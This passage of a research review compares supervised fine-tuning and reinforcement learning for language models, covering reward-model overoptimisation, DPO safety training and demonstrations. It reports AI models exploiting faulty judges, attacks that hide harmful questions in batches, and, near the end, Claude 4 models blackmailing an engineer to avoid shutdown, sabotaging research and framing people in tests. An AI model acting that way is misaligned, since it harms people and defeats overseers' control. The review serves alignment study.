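Rare success explains only part of Sagtani and Garg's result. Their base model averaged 0.34 before training, so it already earned partial credit on many tasks. The explanation fits best on the four shifted "trap" tasks, where the most prominent line in the log points to the wrong fault. The base model scored 0.10 on these tasks both before and after GRPO alone, while the SFT model scored 1.00. On the other tasks, 60 steps of GRPO may have been too few.

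### Mistakes that the model repeats

After SFT the model succeeded often, so rare success can't explain why further reinforcement learning added so little. Sagtani and Garg suggest that the remaining errors were too consistent. Suppose one model scores 0.75 on every attempt at a task because it always gets the same setting wrong. Another scores 1.0 on half its attempts and 0.5 on the rest. Both average 0.75, but the first model's advantages are all zero, while GRPO can reinforce the second model's better attempts.

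A check for repeated errors compared three answers from the SFT model to each task. On the shifted set, the three answers averaged a perfect score on 78 of the 241 tasks. On 89 of the other 163, all three received the same imperfect score. GRPO changed the average score on only 24 of the shifted tasks, and never by more than 17 points.

The consistency is real but doesn't fully explain the result, because scores did vary on the other 74 imperfect tasks, which gave the model something to learn from. Training also sampled answers in groups of eight and with more randomness, so scores would have varied within a group more often than they did across the three test answers. Sagtani and Garg present the mechanism as a hypothesis and predict that reinforcement learning will add more when the errors left after SFT are random.

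An experiment with a small web-browsing model supports that prediction. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), GRPO at first failed to improve on the SFT model at any learning rate. The researchers then tested the SFT model on 119 browser tasks and picked ten on which random sampling succeeded more often than always choosing the most probable next token. On a line-drawing task, for example, the most probable answer never worked, but sampled answers worked more than half the time. The best GRPO setting raised success on the ten tasks from 20% to 42%, with an interval of 8 to 40 points for the gain. The gain would probably be smaller on a typical set of tasks, because the researchers chose these ten for their room to improve and report the best of six settings. Still, checking whether sampling beats the most probable answer takes little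 compute and helps predict whether reinforcement learning is likely to help.

### A stronger teacher or a longer search

The best-known case in favour of demonstrations comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers used two methods to train Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. One was SFT on 800,000 samples that DeepSeek had generated with its much larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The other was more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in per cent:

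| Test | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's samples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 83.3 | 60.0 |
| MATH-500 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.2 | 40.2 |

DeepSeek concluded that distilling a stronger model works better for small models than large-scale reinforcement learning, and takes much less compute. But this comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which had itself learned from rewards, like the best teacher in Hou and colleagues' experiments. The tests were also in subjects that both kinds of training covered, so they show which model learned more, but not which would do better on an unfamiliar kind of task.

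The base model strongly affected what reinforcement learning could achieve. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. The answers became longer and repetitive, but not more accurate. With the largest model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, reinforcement learning alone raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Size wasn't the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version.

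Better reinforcement learning has since narrowed the gap. *DAPO* started from the same Qwen2.5-32B model, used no demonstrations, and reached 50% on AIME 2024, after a first attempt with ordinary GRPO had reached only 30%. *VAPO* (2025) raised the figure to 60.4%. Its method adds an SFT-style loss on the model's own correct answers, because these are scarce on hard problems. Its score is still 12 points below that of SFT on DeepSeek-R1's samples.

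Mistral found no such gap. In *Magistral* (2025), its researchers trained three versions of a 24-billion-parameter model, one with SFT on a larger model's reasoning, one with reinforcement learning alone, and one with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

| Test | SFT | Reinforcement learning | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
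| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |
| GPQA | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |

One possible reason is that Mistral's teacher was weaker, scoring 73.6% on AIME 2024 compared with 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Another is that Mistral's model started out stronger, which gave reinforcement learning far more successes to learn from. In a related experiment on a 24-billion-parameter model, Mistral's starting checkpoint already solved 32% of the AIME 2024 problems, whereas Qwen2.5-32B started near zero in the DAPO experiments. Mistral's results do not show which explanation is right, but both fit the idea that demonstrations matter most when the teacher can do things the student almost never does.

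*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests that idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. It compares a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics base model with two trained versions, one using reinforcement learning and the other using SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The SFT model solved more problems than the base model, however many attempts they had. The reinforcement learning model appeared to be limited to problems the base model could already solve with enough attempts.

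The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports a similar result for an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's answers. Further reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0%. Using on-policy distillation instead raised the score to 74.4% and that share to 93.3%, with about a tenth of the computing time.

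*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that when the base model is unlikely to produce good responses, there are some problems on which any algorithm that learns from rewards needs either very many reward evaluations or very many samples. Demonstrations avoid the need to search for good responses by supplying them directly.

### Harmless answers and helpful ones

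Demonstrations can also work very well when most good answers are alike. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, ran SFT on GPT-4's answers for two tasks. One required the model to stay harmless when given prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, and the other required it to be helpful. On the harmlessness task, the SFT model scored higher than GPT-4's own answers, according to a public reward model. It did not reach GPT-4's level on the helpfulness task.

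Sun and van der Schaar's explanation is that harmless answers vary less than helpful ones. The same polite refusal suits many dangerous requests, while a helpful answer has to address the specific question. SFT's mass-covering tendency does little damage when the expert's answers are nearly always similar. This resembles the result on MATH, where SFT beat best-of-N on the problems with the least variation in reward.

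The two tests differ in other ways, though. The harmlessness model was GPT-2, trained on about 25,600 demonstrations, while the helpfulness model was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 42,700. GPT-4's content filter also blocked some of the harmful test prompts, which may have lowered the score that SFT had to beat. Both tests used prompts from the same dataset as training, so neither involved a shift in prompts.

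Beating the demonstrator does not mean that SFT had nothing left to gain from judgements. Sun and van der Schaar sampled several answers from the SFT model and chose the best with a reward model trained on human preferences. When GPT-4 compared the chosen answers with those of the SFT model alone, the results were:

| Task | Chosen answer won | Tie | SFT answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 49% | 26% | 25% |
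| Helpfulness | 94% | 4% | 2% |

The reward model helped on both tasks, but far more on helpfulness. This fits the idea that choosing well between answers matters more when good answers vary.

A reward model can be trained without human preferences. Sun and van der Schaar trained one to tell the SFT model's answers from the base model's, treating the SFT answers as better. They avoided using GPT-4's answers as the good examples because the reward model might then learn to recognise GPT-4's style instead of the quality of the answers. Selecting answers with this reward model beat plain SFT in 68% of comparisons on harmlessness and 93% on helpfulness. So SFT can leave part of the value of demonstrations unused, and a reward model can recover some of it without preference data.

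### What the successful demonstrations had in common

Good demonstrations are the clearest common feature of these cases. The GPU tasks came with perfect answers, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 were much stronger than the models trained to copy them. Quality matters because the property that lets SFT learn a rare right answer quickly also lets it learn a wrong one. When Lin and Ie replaced 20% of the FinQA training answers with wrong ones, the score for pure likelihood training fell from 21.9% to 15.6%, while the score for a compromise between likelihood and reward training fell only from 30.5% to 29.6%.

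The GPU and harmlessness tasks also had few acceptable answers, so copying the expert's choice had little downside. DeepSeek's mathematics problems fit this description less well because each has one correct final answer but many possible solutions. The student needed 800,000 samples, compared with 1,200 for the GPU tasks.

The evidence that successes were rare is strongest for DeepSeek's Qwen model and the GPU trap tasks. Sun and van der Schaar report average scores, so it is unclear how often GPT-2 gave a harmless answer before training. SFT may lose its advantage when the base model can find good answers by itself. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found that GRPO beat SFT by 8 to 9 points when SFT used the model's own correct answers as training data and both methods had the same rollout budget.

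Developers commonly use demonstrations to help a model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a model for operations research, which uses mathematics to plan deliveries, schedules and the like. Its developers ran only 25 SFT updates on 1,410 checked demonstrations before switching to GRPO. Of those demonstrations, 405 came from a group of problems the base model had never solved. DeepSeek now also trains a separate expert for each subject with SFT and then GRPO, and merges the experts into one model by on-policy distillation (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

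A developer can also use a demonstration without training the model to copy it. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), the model gets the opening of a reference solution and has to finish it. The method adjusts the opening's length so that some attempts succeed and others fail, and it trains the model only on the part the model wrote. Ordinary GRPO solved about 35% of the hard problems in 16 attempts, which left many problems without a useful signal. A substantial fraction of these became learnable when the model was given openings.

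## When rewards and preferences generalise badly

Training on rewards can also go wrong when the model often succeeds. Its reward can keep rising on the training prompts while its performance on other prompts gets worse, and a judge that was accurate at the start of training can become unreliable as the model's answers change. RLHF kept its lead over SFT when the input changed from Reddit posts to news, but other shifts are harder to handle.

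### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small model that clearly shows the first problem. Each prompt is a multiple-choice question labelled either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the same questions appear under both labels. They used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to play two characters. "Alice" answers correctly on A and refuses on B, while "Bob" does the reverse. Both give their names before responding. Each character appeared in half of the 1,500 training transcripts, and the model learned to answer as each about half the time.

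The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on A prompts only, rewarding correct answers but not the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while its accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero. The questions were the same, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. When the researchers trained on B instead, the model shifted to answering as Bob, and its accuracy on A fell to zero.

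This model gives different answers to the same prompt, so reinforcement learning can favour some answers over others. But each character also behaves differently on different kinds of prompt, so selecting the character that does better on A also determines how the model behaves on B.

The mathematics treats the model as a mixture of fixed policies:

π(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x), where wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(ηⱼ)

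The model is a mixture of components πᵢ with weights wᵢ, and training can change only the scores η that set the weights. If rᵢ is a component's average reward on the training prompts and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture, each score changes at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every component with less than the highest rᵢ shrinks to zero. Behaviour on other prompts does not affect rᵢ or, therefore, which components lose their weight.

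Suppose Alice is right on 60% of A prompts and Bob on none, and each starts with a weight of one half. The average reward is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. One step of size one raises Alice's weight to 57% and accuracy on A from 30% to 34%. If Bob is right on 60% of B prompts and Alice on none, accuracy on B falls from 30% to 26%. With continuous updates, Alice's weight reaches 90% after about 11 units of time and 99% after about 90.

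The measured accuracies started at 0.40 instead of 0.30 because the researchers always chose the model's most probable token during testing, which exaggerates small differences between the two weights. In a preliminary test with random sampling, accuracy on A rose from 0.30 to 0.60, matching the calculation.

By the second part of the theorem, when components tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead. A policy that answers on both A and B can therefore lose weight to Alice, because it earns no more reward on A than she does. If that policy started with 10% of the weight, and Alice and Bob with 45% each, the same update rule would leave it with only 3% by the time Bob had fallen to 1%, and Alice would have 96%.

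### How far the result extends

Barzdukas and colleagues repeated the experiment with several changes. The table gives accuracy before and after reinforcement learning, in per cent.

| Change to the experiment | Prompts used in training | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (Gemma 3 27B) | 46 → 92 | 44 → 0 |
| No labels; two different question sets | 17 → 34 | 37 → 0 |
| Wrong answers in place of refusals | 40 → 65 | 40 → 15 |
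| Characters reason in English or Chinese, without names | 38 → 87 | 55 → 11 |

In another version, prompts carry a year and each character refuses questions from after its own cutoff. Training on 2025 prompts improved answers for 2025, and further training on 2026 prompts did the same for 2026. Accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout, so a developer who kept retraining on recent tasks would always have had a model that failed on the next year's tasks.

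Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is deliberately artificial. SFT created the mixture of characters, tied good answers on one label to refusals on the other, and included no character that answers everything. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can destroy performance outside its training prompts without loss of ability, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training creates such links.

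They did not test whether further demonstrations would avoid the problem, so we can only reason about the answer. Demonstrations of correct answers to B prompts would show the model what to do on those prompts. Demonstrations on A prompts alone would leave its behaviour on B prompts unspecified, as the reward did, and might shift the model towards Alice even faster. In the two-component calculation, a demonstration that only Alice could have written raises Alice's score at an initial rate of 0.5, compared with 0.15 for the reward. Rewards on both kinds of prompt could also help, because a real network can learn to answer as Alice on A and as Bob on B. Here, the choice of training prompts matters more than the choice between demonstrations and rewards.

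### Judges outside their training data

In the Alice and Bob experiment, the reward was always right. But a reward model has to score responses that look less and less like its training data as the policy changes, even if the prompts stay the same. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that this shift can make the reward model's scores miscalibrated or easier to exploit.

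*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score does no harm because the ranking stays the same. An error that favours a particular kind of behaviour, such as a bonus for confident wording, is much worse because optimisation produces more of that behaviour.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Smaller "proxy" reward models learned from its comparisons, and the researchers optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score continued to climb. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

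best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-N would do best at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25, and the whole gain would be gone at d = 5.

Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty acted only as a form of early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

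How much optimisation a given dataset can support is a more recent question. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the true gain from M comparisons, within a KL budget of K, is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a budget of about log(pM), extra optimisation brings no further guaranteed gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The returns from more data are also very small. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%.

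They checked this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, and log M explained 99.0%, so the results are stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The experiments relied on best-of-N and a reweighting of stored samples, without human preferences or policy training.

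Over-optimisation also appears when models trained with full reinforcement learning are given new kinds of test. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions. A cheap model judged each answer against a list of criteria, and a stronger model from another company regularly graded answers to a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the cheap judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

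The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a fixed bias in either judge could not make the two scores move in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raised the reward. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the average science score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%.

Retraining the reward model as the policy changes may not be enough to prevent over-optimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), reinforcement learning over-optimised a single-score reward model within 200 steps of every update. A reward model that also learned from an expert model's written feedback was more robust.

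A reward model can fail even before any optimisation against it starts, if the subject changes enough. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on mathematics solutions and measured how often they gave the better of two responses the higher score, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | DPO's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Similar mathematics solutions | 98% | 97% |
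| Mathematics solutions in a different form | 92% | 52% |
| General chat and code | 56% | 52% |

By comparison, Kirk and colleagues' reward model lost only about four points going from Reddit posts to news, which may be one reason RLHF performed so well under that shift.

### Does safety training with DPO carry over?

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its preference pairs still cover only some situations. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested how well DPO teaches models to refuse harmful requests in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They took three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters whose safety training had been removed, trained them on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, and tested them on three other collections of harmful requests.

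DPO reduced the models' average rate of harmful responses to the test requests from about 85% to 23.5%. "Weak transfer" here means that many failures remain despite this large improvement. After DPO, failures were more common for kinds of harm with little training data. The models responded harmfully to 29.7% of test prompts about kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, compared with 16.5% for better-covered kinds. The less-covered kinds accounted for 39% of the test prompts.

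A different training schedule cut the average rate of harmful responses from 23.5% to 9.9%, and the rate for the poorly covered kinds of harm from 29.7% to 7.5%. The researchers sorted the pairs by whether the model's own answer was already closer to the safe response or the unsafe one, then trained from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages, updating DPO's reference model after each stage.

They also found that 82% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used safety dataset, were themselves unsafe. Labellers had marked them only as safer than the alternative. The researchers removed such pairs before training, but a developer who used the dataset as published would make many harmful responses more likely relative to worse ones.

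DPO can also teach a model to rank responses without changing what it writes. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. One attempt reached near-perfect scores on the training pairs, yet the model refused none of 16 new requests. This resembles the policy that could recognise Hamiltonian cycles but never produce one.

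Transfer is sometimes much better. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) studied attacks that hide harmful questions in a batch of harmless ones. After DPO on batches of five questions, Llama-3.1-8B resisted every attack in batches of twelve, even when the harmless questions came from categories absent from the training data. But training and testing used the same kind of attack, so this shift was narrower than a shift to a new kind of harm.

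Kumar, Smith and Yadav did not compare DPO with SFT, so their results don't show that demonstrations would transfer better. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect both methods to share a weakness. Under its assumptions, safety training with either method acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response, which leaves the model vulnerable once a harmful answer has begun. SFT can also undo existing safety behaviour, as it did when used to teach models long mathematical reasoning.

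### Demonstrations that explain themselves

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in safety training, which consisted largely of RLHF on ordinary chats. The tests differed from that training distribution because they had the model act on its own and use tools.

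Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different demonstrations to test what would generalise, then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Demonstrations | Training tokens | Rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations much like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
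| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Demonstrations that showed only the right action had little effect, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the tests. Demonstrations that also explained the action helped far more. This fits the card game result, where demonstrations transferred to new card values only when they included written reasoning. In this case, however, the reasoning was an explanation addressed to the user rather than a hidden chain of thought.

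The advice data look very unlike the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. The model trained on these data also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, whereas training on scenarios close to the tests mostly improved behaviour on the tests themselves. The quality of the advice also mattered. Claude had rewritten each piece to follow its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave, and without that step the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

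In the experiments, a preference model failed as a judge under distribution shift. Selecting demonstrations with the preference model used for RLHF gave worse results than simply checking that the AI had resisted the temptation. The researchers think the preference model, much like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of good behaviour in these situations.

These results don't show that SFT is better than reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues used SFT for most of the experiments because it was quicker, and they report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards. More varied reinforcement learning also helped. Adding tool descriptions and more complex instructions to chat-based training made the model improve faster on the tests, even though it never needed the tools and the users' requests stayed the same.

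In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which are neither demonstrations nor judgements, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if later training encourages that.
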